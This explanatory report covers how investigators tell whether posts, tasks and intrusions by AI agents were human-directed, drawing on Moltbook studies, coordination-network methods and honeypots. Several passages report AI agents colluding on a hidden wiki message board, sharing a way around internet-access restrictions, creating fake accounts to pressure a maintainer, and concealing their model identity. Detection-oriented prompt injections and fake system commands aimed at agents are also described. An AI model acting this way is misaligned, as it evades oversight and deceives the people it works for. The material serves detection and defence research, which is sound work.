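Agents' accounts have recognisable writing styles. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 50 accounts had written a text. It was right 89.6 percent of the time on Moltbook and 45.8 percent on Reddit. When it used only eight features of style, such as sentence length and the rate of questions, it was right 48.6 percent of the time on Moltbook and 14.7 percent on Reddit. But identifying an agent's account does not identify a person, since the agent's style comes from the model, the persona file and whatever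 the agent has picked up from its owner.

### Agents that resemble their owners

The best evidence on that last influence is Luo and colleagues' comparison of agents with their owners. The researchers compared each agent's pooled posts with a pool of up to ten of its owner's recent tweets, excluding the tweets owners had used to claim their agents. They measured 43 features: 6 of topic, 7 of moral and political values, 12 of emotion and 18 of style. For each feature, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if owners and agents fall in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

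The correlations were statistically significant for 37 of the 43 features, including capital letters (0.174), cryptocurrency (0.166) and the use of "they" and related pronouns (0.142). The median was only 0.067. For comparison, the researchers cite earlier work that puts the consistency of one person's style across platforms at about 0.10 to 0.15.

Many owners and agents discuss AI and cryptocurrency, so some resemblance might come from the shared subject. To check this, the researchers randomly reassigned agents to owners 10,000 times. The same 37 features stood out from the random pairings. When they shuffled agents only among pairs with the same mix of topics, 28 of 30 non-topic features still stood out.

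They also compared whole texts using embeddings. A neural network turned each person's or agent's writing into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The average similarity was 0.288 between agents and their own owners and 0.205 between random pairs.

This difference is clear across thousands of pairs but would help little in a single case. Similarity among the true pairs had a standard deviation of 0.171, about twice the gap between the averages. If random pairs vary as much and both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a true pair would be more similar than a random one only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

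The resemblance persisted among the roughly 5,300 agents without a public bio, which the researchers used as a loose proxy for agents that owners had not configured. Of the 37 features, 33 remained significant, and the median correlation was slightly higher, at 0.074. Pairs that were alike in one respect also tended to be alike in others, which the researchers take as a sign that agents absorb habits through everyday use. They acknowledge that a single detailed persona file could have the same effect, and describe their conclusion as "one of consistency, not proof".

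The agents may also have influenced their owners' tweets. The paper rules this out because the tweets supposedly came before the agents, but the researchers collected each owner's latest tweets up to 7 February 2026, including any written after the agent had started posting. By then, some owners may have been tweeting about their agents or using them to draft tweets.

If agents do absorb their owners' habits through everyday use, a similar writing style does not show that the owner directed a post. Private details don't show it either, because an agent with access to the owner's files and chats can publish them on its own. The researchers found information about the owner in 14 percent of posts, mostly about work but sometimes about debts or illness. One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts, which few owners would ask an agent to announce.

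### Machine prose that people approved

An experiment on Reddit provides the opposite case. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted model-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a model wrote 16 candidate replies for each discussion, and another model chose the winner in a knockout tournament. In some cases, a model had first guessed the original poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. A semi-automated account then published the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

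404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as a rape survivor or as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers say that users never said they suspected AI had written the comments.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a statement in which the researchers said that they wrote none of the comments but manually reviewed each one to make sure it was not harmful. It is unclear how careful they were. Their summary does not give the number of comments they rejected or changed, and the software developer Simon Willison asked how a comment with an invented identity could have passed a check for unethical content. The reviewers either read quickly or did not consider a false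 life story unethical.

Even a cursory approval makes these comments human-directed, because a person saw each one and allowed it to be posted. A perfect detector would have identified all of them as machine-written, but inferring from this that the model acted autonomously would have been wrong. The model chose the arguments and wording, so the comments are still evidence of how models try to persuade people, but the researchers are responsible for posting them.

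### What agents write about their instructions

Agents on Moltbook often mention their owners. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports that the phrase "my human" appears about 94 times per 1,000 messages. Because Moltbook's own instructions encouraged agents to talk about their owners, the phrase does not show that an owner was involved in a particular post.

Statements on behalf of agents as a group may come from very few sources. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked for posts written on behalf of AI agents collectively that made claims about, for example, their rights or threats to them. Only 26 of 227 authors wrote such posts, and two of them wrote 44 percent of the total. The researchers note that prompts or training could explain this pattern, and that they could not verify that every account was non-human.

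An agent's claim that nobody told it to post something is weak evidence. A person may have typed the claim or told the agent to make it. Even if the agent wrote it unprompted, it can report an earlier instruction only if that instruction is still in its files, and if asked, it may give a plausible answer even when the instruction is gone. It may also describe an instruction in its persona file as part of its own character. The claim is therefore likely to appear whether or not a person directed the post, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

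Accidental traces are better evidence. For example, the refusals that exposed the fox8 botnet each implied a request. If an agent publishes part of its prompt by mistake, the wording may show what someone asked for, although it could also come from the agent's own notes.

### Changes of style within one account

If an agent's style suddenly changes for one post, its operator may have stepped in. Recognising such a change requires knowing how much the agent's style normally varies. Goyal and colleagues measured this for authors with at least five posts or comments. Posts and comments varied 36 percent less in length within a Moltbook account than within a Reddit account, and sentence length varied 30 percent less. But agents were no more consistent than Reddit users in most other features, and were less consistent in their use of exclamation marks and expressions of certainty. An unusually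 long post is therefore more noteworthy than one full of exclamation marks.

False alarms can outnumber rare interventions, just as they can outnumber rare bots. Suppose an agent's account has 200 posts, of which the operator typed two. A detector that recognises 97 percent of machine prose will mislabel about six of the agent's 198 posts as human. If it also catches both of the operator's posts, only two of the eight flagged posts will be real interventions. The error rate would probably be higher on short posts. Several flagged posts in a row would be stronger evidence of an intervention if the errors were independent, but a persona file that requires slang and spelling mistakes could cause the same error repeatedly.

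A real change of style can also have an innocent cause, such as the operator switching models or the agent revising its own persona file. Style can also change with the subject, since people and agents both write differently about grief than about share prices. An analyst can allow for this by comparing the post with the agent's other posts on the same subject.

Tests on texts of mixed authorship suggest that many human interventions would not visibly change an agent's writing style. When a model rewrites a person's draft, detectors often classify the result as AI prose, so an operator who sends rough notes to the agent will get back a post in its usual style. Desai and colleagues' tests have no separate category for model drafts in which a person corrects a few words. Such edits may be common among operators who approve posts before publication, and changing "might" to "will" could alter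 what a post commits someone to while barely changing its style.

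## Account creation, ownership and coordination

A person who runs fifty agents can give each one its own schedule, persona and model, so no single account looks unusual in its timing or style. But somebody has to register the accounts, connect them to the internet, pay for them and put them to work. Investigators look for signs that one person did these things for several accounts.

### Registration and profiles

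Operators who need many accounts often create them with a script. The accounts may then be created a few seconds apart, have numbered names, or share the same photo and biography. These similarities suggest a common operator only if accounts run by independent people would seldom share them, so an investigator needs to know how rare each one is.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li looked for batches of related agent names on Moltbook. A program removed trailing numbers and common endings such as "bot", "ai" and "gpt", then grouped agents whose names had become identical. It placed 6,823 of the 22,020 agents in the original dataset, or 31 percent, in groups of three or more. One operator probably registered most of the 167 agents called coalition_node. But 125 agents were in a group called "Gpt", and many people could independently name an agent after the model it runs on. Li found only a weak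 association between batch names and regular posting, and took this to mean that batches indicate a capacity to coordinate agents rather than continual prompting.

The owners' Twitter profiles are also ambiguous. Of 18,651 owner accounts, 5,765 had no followers, and 1,247 had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern Li considered typical of automated sign-ups. A newcomer who opened a Twitter account just to claim an agent and accepted a handle Twitter suggested would look the same.

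Several accounts can also use the same handle in turn. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) found 7,879 Twitter accounts that had shared a handle with at least one other account. In March 2017, 23 accounts used the handle @GullyMN49 within five days, perhaps to keep a persona going after people had reported it. Another six accounts rotated seven handles, some supporting Donald Trump and some opposing him, and posed as fundraisers for both sides. Shared handles are strong evidence that accounts are linked because Twitter lets only one account hold a handle at a time, so somebody has to arrange each transfer or claim the handle when it becomes free.

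### What a platform can see

The public usually cannot see the strongest evidence that two accounts share an owner. Two accounts that log in from the same phone, use the same recovery email address or pay with the same card very probably belong to one person or household. A shared network address is good evidence if it belongs to a house, but weak evidence if it belongs to a university or mobile carrier. Many agents run on rented servers, so agents with unrelated operators may have addresses at the same cloud company. That company knows who pays for each server, but the people running the site where the agents post usually don't.

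Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses such records to investigate what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior. It defines this as an organized effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central and people use them to mislead others about who they are and what they are doing. Meta says it acts on this behavior regardless of what the accounts post. Its investigators can compare logins, devices, contact details and advertising payments, including those from accounts it has already removed. Outsiders have to work from public names, pictures, posts and timestamps.

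This definition only partly fits AI agents. An account that openly belongs to an agent is not fake in the way that an account with a stolen photo and invented biography is. But if one operator uses a hundred such agents to praise a product, readers who assume the agents have different owners are still misled. In a UK government test in July 2026, an agent itself created fake accounts to put pressure on a software maintainer, so fake accounts don't prove that a person chose to deceive anyone.

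### How a coordination network works

Researchers without access to a platform's private records can look for accounts that act too much alike. Pacheco and colleagues developed a general method for this, which can be set out in five steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning some behavior that independent users would rarely share. It might be the same image, the same sequence of hashtags or the same set of retweets.
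2. Connect each account to its traces, then connect any two accounts that have a trace in common.
3. Give each connection a weight according to how much the two accounts share, counting rare traces more than popular ones.
4. Remove connections that could easily have arisen by chance.
5. Extract the clusters of accounts that remain connected.

As an invented example, suppose a forum has 100 posts, and five accounts, A to E, each comment on 10 of them. An account's trace is the set of posts it comments on. A simple weight for a pair of accounts is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of posts both commented on divided by the number at least one commented on. A and B both commented on 6 posts and together covered 14, so their weight is 6/14, or 0.43.

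If both accounts chose their posts at random, they would share one post on average. The probability of sharing exactly k is

P(k) = C(10, k) · C(90, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the probabilities for k and every higher number gives the last column.

| Pair | Posts shared | Jaccard weight | Probability of sharing at least this many |
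|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.43 | 1 in 31,000 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.33 | 1 in 1,500 |
| B and C | 5 | 0.33 | 1 in 1,500 |
| D and E | 2 | 0.11 | 26% |
| C and D | 1 | 0.05 | 67% |
| The other five pairs | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, only the connections between A, B and C remain, so the method finds one cluster of three accounts.

The same cut-off would be too low for a larger forum. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, and if each account still commented on 10 of 100 posts at random, about 335 pairs would share five or more by chance. The calculation also assumes that every post is equally likely to attract comments. If half the forum comments on a famous post, the fact that two accounts both did so is weak evidence of a link between them. One remedy is to weight each post by the logarithm of the number of accounts divided by the number that commented on it. Among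 1,000 accounts, a post with 500 commenters then gets a weight of 0.7 and a post with 5 commenters gets 5.3. Analysts can also shuffle the real data many times, keeping each account's activity and each post's popularity fixed, to see how much overlap occurs by chance.

Pacheco and colleagues suggested shuffling for future work. In three of their five case studies, they kept the heaviest 0.5 or 1 percent of connections. Such a rule always keeps some connections, even in data without any coordination, so they recommended inspecting the clusters by hand. Among accounts posting images of the Hong Kong protests, they found three clusters with 315 accounts in total, one supporting the protesters and two opposing them. In two of the three case studies with Botometer scores, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

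Another case study shows how a cluster can form without one person running the accounts. Pacheco and colleagues linked Twitter accounts that posted identical sequences of at least five hashtags on the same day during the 2018 American midterm campaign. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had tweeted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on behalf of its users when someone died from gun violence. The method correctly detected a common source for the tweets, but the accounts could still belong to hundreds of people who had chosen to use the app.

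Other researchers have built similar networks from other traces. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a toolkit that connects accounts that tweet the same or similar text, share the same link, or retweet or reply to the same tweet. *TeleTwin* (2026) points out that most detectors rely on such surface overlap. An operator can now have a language model write a different text for every account, which removes copied wording as a trace, but the accounts may still share a link, a target or a schedule.

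### Who owned Moltbook's agents

Outsiders briefly saw Moltbook's private records. While browsing the site, researchers at Wiz found a key in its public code that gave access to the whole database. The count of about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents came from this database, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* puts the average at 88 agents per owner. The database also contained the owners' email addresses, which the site did not display. An investigator could have used these to group agents more reliably than by name.

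The average of 88 agents per owner may be far from what a typical owner had. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents someone could register, so one person running a loop could have added hundreds of thousands. If 16,999 owners had one agent each and one owner had all the rest, the average would still be 88. Some agents may also have had no recorded owner, since *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) notes that the site included agents that nobody had claimed through Twitter.

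Most registered agents also did nothing visible. Li's fourteen days of data contain 55,932 agents, fewer than 4 percent of the 1.5 million registered. Even if all of them belonged to the 18,651 owners Li identified, they would average only three per owner. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of registered agents to owners supports this for registrations, but the agents that posted may have had much more varied ownership.

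The breach also weakened the link between an agent's account and its owner. The database included every agent's API key, so anyone who found it could post as any agent. Outsiders could also change existing posts, which Wiz tested by rewriting one. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January (UTC), and the site had closed the last known hole by 01:00 the next morning. Anyone who had already copied a key could presumably have kept using it until Moltbook cancelled the old login tokens before reopening.

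The earliest posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency and hostility to humans all date from 28 to 30 January, when the database was probably open. Wiz reports no tampering apart from its own test, so the owners or their agents probably wrote most of these posts. But a post from any one account in that period is weaker evidence about its owner than it would be on a secure site.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

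Li's strongest case of common control involves four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in the original dataset, or 32.4 percent. Of their 118,455 comments with usable timestamps, 118,199 appeared on 5 February. That averages more than one comment per second for a whole day, so software must have posted them.

In 877 cases, at least two of the four accounts commented on the same post. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three-quarters of the gaps were shorter than a minute. The accounts also chose similar posts, 97 to 99 percent of which had fewer than 10 upvotes, compared with about 60 percent for other commenters. They commented an average of 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other comments. Li concluded that one person's script was working through a list of posts and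 leaving a comment from each account.

Half of the gaps in Li's data were 12 seconds or less, which a rough calculation shows is suspicious. Suppose two unrelated accounts each wait a random time before commenting, with an average of 12 minutes and shorter waits more common than longer ones (an exponential distribution). The median gap between their comments would be 12 × ln 2, or 8.3 minutes, and only 1.7 percent of gaps would be 12 seconds or less.

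However, the waiting times of unrelated bots may not be independent. If two bots watch the same feed and reply as soon as a post appears, they will often comment within seconds of each other, and a few very late replies could raise the average wait to 12 minutes. The four accounts' shared timetable helps to rule this out. All four were nearly silent before 5 February, flooded the site with comments that day and then almost stopped, with their share of comments falling from 32.1 to 0.5 percent. Four independent operators would be unlikely to do this unless something on the site had prompted them all.

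Li also used embeddings to score how similar the comments' wording was. Comments by the same account had an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for ordinary commenters, so these four accounts wrote unusually varied text. Li saw this as evidence against a single operator and suggested that there were several operators or a deliberately varied set of prompts.

Comments from different accounts in the group had an average similarity of 0.160, practically the same as comments from the same account. This makes it less likely that the accounts had several operators. If four people had configured four agents separately, each agent's comments would probably resemble each other more than they resembled the other agents' comments. A single program that generated the comments and distributed them among the accounts would produce similar figures within and between accounts. This evidence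 is suggestive rather than decisive, because replies to varied posts may differ so much in subject that embeddings hide any personal style.

Common control is still the best explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the activity a person chose. The operator may have written the prompts and the list of targets, or told an agent to gain attention and let it work out how. The varied wording suggests that a model wrote the comments, but a model could have written them in either case.

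10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes an even faster flood on 31 January from two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman. They published 5,295 copies of the "Karma for Karma" message, 4,999 of them in one minute, and another 1,884 posts with fake system commands meant to make other agents upvote and follow. The security firm judged that a single operator probably controlled both accounts, since they had similar names and took part in both campaigns. But a copycat could have chosen a similar name and repeated the message. Someone other than the registered owner could also have used the exposed keys to post from the accounts.

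### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman.ai, the marketplace where agents offer people paid tasks, opened in February 2026 and gives outsiders an unusually direct clue about how each task was posted. Its public records contain an account ID that begins differently for each type of login. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* analysed the 303 tasks visible on 20 February:

| Login | Tasks | Share |
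|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 67.3% |
| API key | 52 | 17.2% |
| MCP, a standard way to connect models to tools | 47 | 15.5% |

The server appears to assign these prefixes, so users cannot choose one that makes them look human. But software can also operate a web browser, so the 99 tasks posted through an API key or MCP are a minimum count of automated posts. A separate field meant to identify the type of poster was almost useless because it contained "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task posted through an API key or MCP.

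To find reused templates, the researchers used a standard text-matching program to compare task titles. It doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the titles, so two 50-character titles with 35 matching characters score 2 × 35 / 100, or 0.7. The researchers grouped titles scoring above 0.7 and found 55 clusters, including repeated software tasks from one MCP account and repeated requests for photos or phone checks from single API keys.

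The account with the median gap of 28 seconds posted 20 tasks under three display names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", and reused templates. The tasks appeared to come from different posters but had the same account ID. In another case, the researchers linked two API keys to one system called GroundAssist. Its tasks asked people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers to a web address. Some tasks gave an address beginning 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer that opens it, so a worker elsewhere could not have used it to send anything back. The researchers took the address as a sign that software had filled in the task automatically.

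The researchers warn that neither programming channel proves autonomy, since a person may also supervise an agent connected through MCP. Their most plausible example of an autonomous request is a $90 task for a 3D model of a robot shell, written from the agent's point of view and including the line "I need a body." The researchers considered the task's precise measurements and the account's rapid posting consistent with autonomous authorship. But an operator who wanted to build a robot for an agent could have asked the agent to write the same advertisement.

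An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently working inside a code editor, posted seven software and design tasks. The researchers suggest that a coding assistant might hire people this way without its user realising. But the public record would look the same if the user had told the assistant to hire a designer, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that a person was behind these sessions.

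### Coordination without tactical orders

Coordinated activity is not always planned, though people often infer that it is. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users on ordinary social media can converge on the same behavior without any agreement. Language-model agents can even develop tactics to support each other when a person has given them only a goal.

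In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 50 agents. They instructed ten of them to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only those ten knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, re-share and follow.

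The researchers compared three settings. In the first, the campaign agents knew their goal but not who else shared it. In the second, they also knew their teammates' identities. In the third, they met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, and a separate agent turned their proposals into a joint strategy. In all three settings, no person chose the agents' actions or told them how to coordinate.

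| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to fellow campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of the campaigners' network | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Same measure for ordinary users | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Density is the share of possible connections that exist. Pacheco and colleagues used the same similarity measure to find coordinated retweeting, so a coordination network would tend to pick out the campaign agents even when they had only a goal. In that setting, 82 percent of their re-shares went to fellow campaigners, compared with about 18 percent if they had re-shared posts from the other 49 accounts at random. The agents could recognise compatible posts by the hashtag and the candidate's name, so they supported each other without knowing that they were a team.

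Orlando and colleagues describe this as coordination without human guidance, which is true of the tactics, but the researchers assigned the goal, the candidate and the hashtag. If a political consultant gave agents the same prompt, the campaign would be human-directed even though the agents chose which posts to re-share. The experiment was also small, with ten campaign agents and three runs of each setting. It shows that coordinated re-sharing can arise without orders to re-share particular posts, but not how often this happens on real networks.

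Agents on Moltbook may appear coordinated without sharing a goal. Mukherjee and colleagues searched 30 days of data for coordination episodes, which they defined as at least a set number of agents acting on the same post or comment within a set number of minutes. Posts with an episode received about six times as many interactions in their first five days as similar posts without one. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a post must attract several early interactions to have an episode. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not ground truth and that coordination can be benign. Unrelated agents whose heartbeats coincide could also meet the definition.

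### Agents on a German wiki

A large incident in mid-2026 provided evidence from outside a simulation. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent investigators, found that thousands of agents had used a little-known German wiki as a message board. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI models doing web research. Over about six weeks, they posted roughly 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers to timed questions and a way around a restriction on their internet access. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki to coordinate.

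Murtuza (2026) tried to measure this coordination in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*. In the first test, Murtuza counted how often different agents edited the same page within a short time, then compared the result with the same data after shuffling the agents' names. The p-value was about 0.0005, so a result this strong would be very unlikely by chance.

The result was wrong because the program had discarded every pair of edits made by the same agent before shuffling. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, and no shuffled version could have more. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of pairs from different agents equaled the total.

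The corrected test gave the opposite result. In 88.55 percent of 27,162 pairs of edits, the two edits came from different agents, a lower share than the shuffled data would predict. Agents tended to edit the same page several times in a row. Yet the text showed extensive cooperation, and Murtuza found language associated with passing on messages, such as "relay", "confirmed" and references to numbered rounds, in 4,320 of 13,692 revisions. The corrected test also excluded eight busy general pages, probably including the front page, where agents had posted many of their messages. Including those pages would have raised the number of pairs to 556,513, and they would have dominated the result. A test can therefore miss real cooperation if it measures the wrong kind of evidence or excludes the places where agents communicate.

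Network addresses could not establish who ran the agents, because the public data contained only five distinct partial addresses, each belonging to only one agent. OpenAI's acknowledgement was much better evidence of common control than anything an outsider could calculate from the edits.

But common control did not mean that a person had ordered the agents to cooperate. The Nightingale Collective defined collusion as agents cooperating for an advantage on their task in a way their developers did not intend, and concluded that these agents had colluded. They had the same developer and assigned tasks, but they appear to have come up with the message board themselves.

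An investigator who had linked all 3,700 names to OpenAI would have correctly identified who controlled the agents, but could still have been wrong about who chose to use the wiki. Linking accounts identifies the people who could have given an order. An investigator needs evidence of the instructions to establish whether they gave it, because a cluster of agents can look the same whether its operator planned each action or only set the goal.

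## Telling AI intruders from human ones

Observers of social networks mostly have to work with the traces an account leaves. People who defend computers can also run experiments, because they control the machine an intruder enters and can plant things on it that a person, a script and a language model will treat differently. They also have long experience of working out the type of attacker from a break-in. Both kinds of evidence can help show whether a language model took part in an attack, but showing whether a person ordered it is much harder.

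### A server with messages for language models

A honeypot is a deliberately vulnerable server that researchers set up to attract intruders and record what they do. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe one they built at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, to look for AI hacking agents. They adapted Cowrie, a free program that imitates a weakly protected server, and ran it at ten internet addresses in various countries. To attract visitors, they gave servers official-sounding names and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

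Most visitors to such a server are simple bots that run a fixed script, and some are people at a keyboard. The researchers tried to pick out language-model agents in four steps:

1. They planted text addressed to a language model in the login message, in some files and in the output of common commands. The text asked the model to do a small extra task before continuing, such as entering a made-up command. This is prompt injection used for defence.
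2. In some versions, the task included a simple question, such as the name of the first US president. A script that cannot interpret the question will not answer it.
3. If a visitor complied, another message asked about its original instructions, for example by requesting a poem about its purpose on the server.
4. They measured how quickly the visitor responded.

The method assumes that scripts cannot answer questions written for people and that people cannot answer as fast as language models. It needs both the hidden-text test and the speed test. Most ordinary bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed alone would not separate them from agents. The hidden text alone would not rule out people. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* acknowledges that a person pretending to be a model can pass that test.

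Reworr and Volkov calibrated the tests on their own agents, which ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A polite message framed as important worked better than a blunt order to ignore previous instructions. The agents were more willing to do an extra task than to reveal their instructions, so the researchers asked for the instructions second. The agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read, think and type. The explainer gives a slightly lower average for most agents, less than 1.5 seconds per command.

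### Fourteen detections in over 16 million attempts

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and detected eight potential agents. Reworr and Volkov's best example is a session that passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. It would have failed under the stricter of the two published cut-offs, 1.5 seconds.

The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16,629,593 attempts up to December 2025. Fourteen passed the text test and were classed as "potential" agents, about one per 1.2 million attempts. Three of those also passed the speed test and were classed as "confirmed".

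The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses. Three of the addresses accounted for ten detections, none of which passed the speed test. The three confirmed agents came from addresses with one detection each. People who had noticed the messages and were experimenting with them would be likely to respond slowly and repeatedly, but a slow agent that returned several times would look the same.

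With so many attempts, even a tiny error rate could account for all the potential agents. If a curious person played along and passed the text test in one of every million ordinary attempts, there would be about 17 false detections, more than the dashboard shows. The speed test is meant to remove such cases, but it leaves only three detections.

The count could also be far too low. An agent that reads the hidden text and ignores it is in neither category, and the tests on GPT-4o agents cannot show how often other attackers' models would ignore it. Reworr and Volkov point out that their servers covered a small part of the internet and only one kind of service. Attackers who use agents against valuable targets might never have visited them.

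### The session that paused

In one session, a visitor followed the instructions in the hidden text but often waited more than 10 seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought the visitor was probably a person, though they could not rule out a slow agent.

A person may also have been copying the server's output into a chatbot and pasting back the commands it suggested. The visitor would then have obeyed the text because the model had read it, and paused because the person needed time to copy and paste. Or an agent may have been doing the work while its operator approved each command. In both cases, the commands would have been human-directed even though a model wrote them.

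The table shows the results to expect from various visitors if the hidden text works on the model they use.

| Visitor | Obeys the hidden text | Replies within about 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | No | Usually |
| Person typing by hand | Occasionally, out of curiosity | No |
| Person pasting a chatbot's commands | Often | No |
| Agent whose operator approves each command | Usually | No |
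| Agent whose operator told it to attack this server | Usually | If the model is fast |
| Agent that chose to attack this server itself | Usually | If the model is fast |

Better records of how commands arrive could separate some of the slow cases. In an interactive session, a typed command usually arrives letter by letter, and a pasted one arrives all at once. But an agent's commands also arrive all at once, so these records could identify typing but could not distinguish a slow agent from a person pasting commands from a chatbot. The last two rows are the same in both columns, and adjusting either test would not change that.

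### Slower models

A fixed limit of 1.5 seconds suits the models of 2024 better than those of 2026, many of which reason at length before they act. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of one attack by Kimi-K3 running in OpenClaw, with gaps of 4.7, 8.9, 6.3 and 8.1 seconds before four consecutive pieces of writing. Palisade's test would have classed that pace as human.

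When agents run on slower models, a fast reply still suggests software, but a slow one no longer suggests a person. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 90 of every 100 agents and 1 of every 100 people reply within 1.5 seconds. A slow reply is then about ten times as likely from a person as from an agent (99 to 10). If slower models reduce the agents' figure from 90 to 10, that ratio falls to 99 to 90, or 1.1, and a slow reply is almost no evidence either way. A fast reply still favours an agent by 10 to 1, but few agents now give one.

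A better test would compare the delay with the length of the text. The last of Kimi-K3's four texts was 58 words long and arrived 8.1 seconds after the previous one, a rate of about 430 words per minute. Someone typing 60 words per minute would have needed 58 seconds. This test would catch slow models that write a lot, but it would help less with short commands, and a person could still paste in text that a chatbot had written.

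Very short gaps can mislead too, because an agent can write a script that sends many requests. In the same study, an agent running on Grok-4.6 gave a server its model's true name and then four other names within 0.4 seconds. Gaps that short probably reflect a script's speed, not the time the model took to decide on each message. Operators can also add delays to imitate a person.

### Newer traps

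Hidden text has also become less effective. Pasquini and colleagues, including Reworr from the Palisade project, tested the same "important message" style of injection on five 2026 models. They used it to ask attacking agents which model and software they were running. In 30 attacks, no agent gave its model's real name.

The agents did respond, however, sending 27 messages to the address named in the text. Some were empty, some gave a placeholder, and some repeated a false name that the researchers had supplied. Such replies might still have been enough for Palisade, which wanted only to find out whether a model was present. But every agent recognised the text as an injection during the attack. In 12 of the 21 attacks the researchers analysed for suspicion, the agent went on to call the server a honeypot or trap because of the injection. An agent that knows it is being tested and replies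 anyway behaves much like a curious person playing along, so a reply is weaker evidence of a model than it was in 2024.

Some newer defences avoid direct instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques, including decoys meant to expose a model-driven attacker. Most of the techniques exploit weaknesses of language models other than their tendency to follow planted text. The defences protected all 11 practice machines on which the researchers tried them. *Let's Build Together* (Trent, 2026) introduces Drosera, an open-source honeypot with a narrower aim than Palisade's. It separates model-driven visitors from ordinary bots, not from people.

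Another approach makes the attacking model stop. Help Net Security explains in *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) that the security company Tracebit sells decoy files and passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. Its researchers added text that asks for something the model's developer has trained it to refuse, and the model often abandoned the whole attack. Schneier (2026) notes in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that this works only on models with such safeguards. Townsend (2026) reports in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that, in related tests, deceptive prompts that sent agents towards decoys and dead ends cut successful attacks by up to 91 percent.

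These defences are meant to protect systems, but they can also help show whether an intruder is using AI. A person has no reason to abandon a break-in after reading a forbidden request, so an intruder who stops at that point was probably relying on a model with safeguards. An intruder who continues could be a person, a model without safeguards, or an agent that recognised the trick.

Pasquini and colleagues' own solution is a honeypot that withholds a valuable-looking file until the visitor completes what seems to be routine paperwork, including naming the model in use and writing several short administrative notes. They call this a shibboleth trap, after the biblical story in which people revealed where they came from by how they pronounced a word. In a direct comparison with hidden text, the trap obtained the model's real name in 14 of 15 attacks.

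In a larger set of attacks using 15 models, the researchers took the first plausible model name an agent gave or, if it gave none, compared its notes with known samples of each model's writing. This combined method identified the right model in 90 to 92 percent of attacks on two of the traps. Comparing the writing alone identified it in 45 percent of attacks on one trap and 54 percent on the other, while guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time.

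When the researchers told six models to give a false name, accuracy based on names fell from 95 to 8 percent, while accuracy based on writing fell only from 81 to 77 percent. A different trap identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, by features such as how long it waits for a slow server. The trap was right in 92 percent of attacks that each used one of four harnesses.

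No people took part in these attacks, so the results do not show how well the traps separate people from agents. A person who pasted in administrative notes written by a chatbot would probably be identified as the chatbot's model. Other work on identifying agents also leaves out this comparison. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), on recognising the models behind web-browsing agents, assumes that the website has already detected that its visitor is automated.

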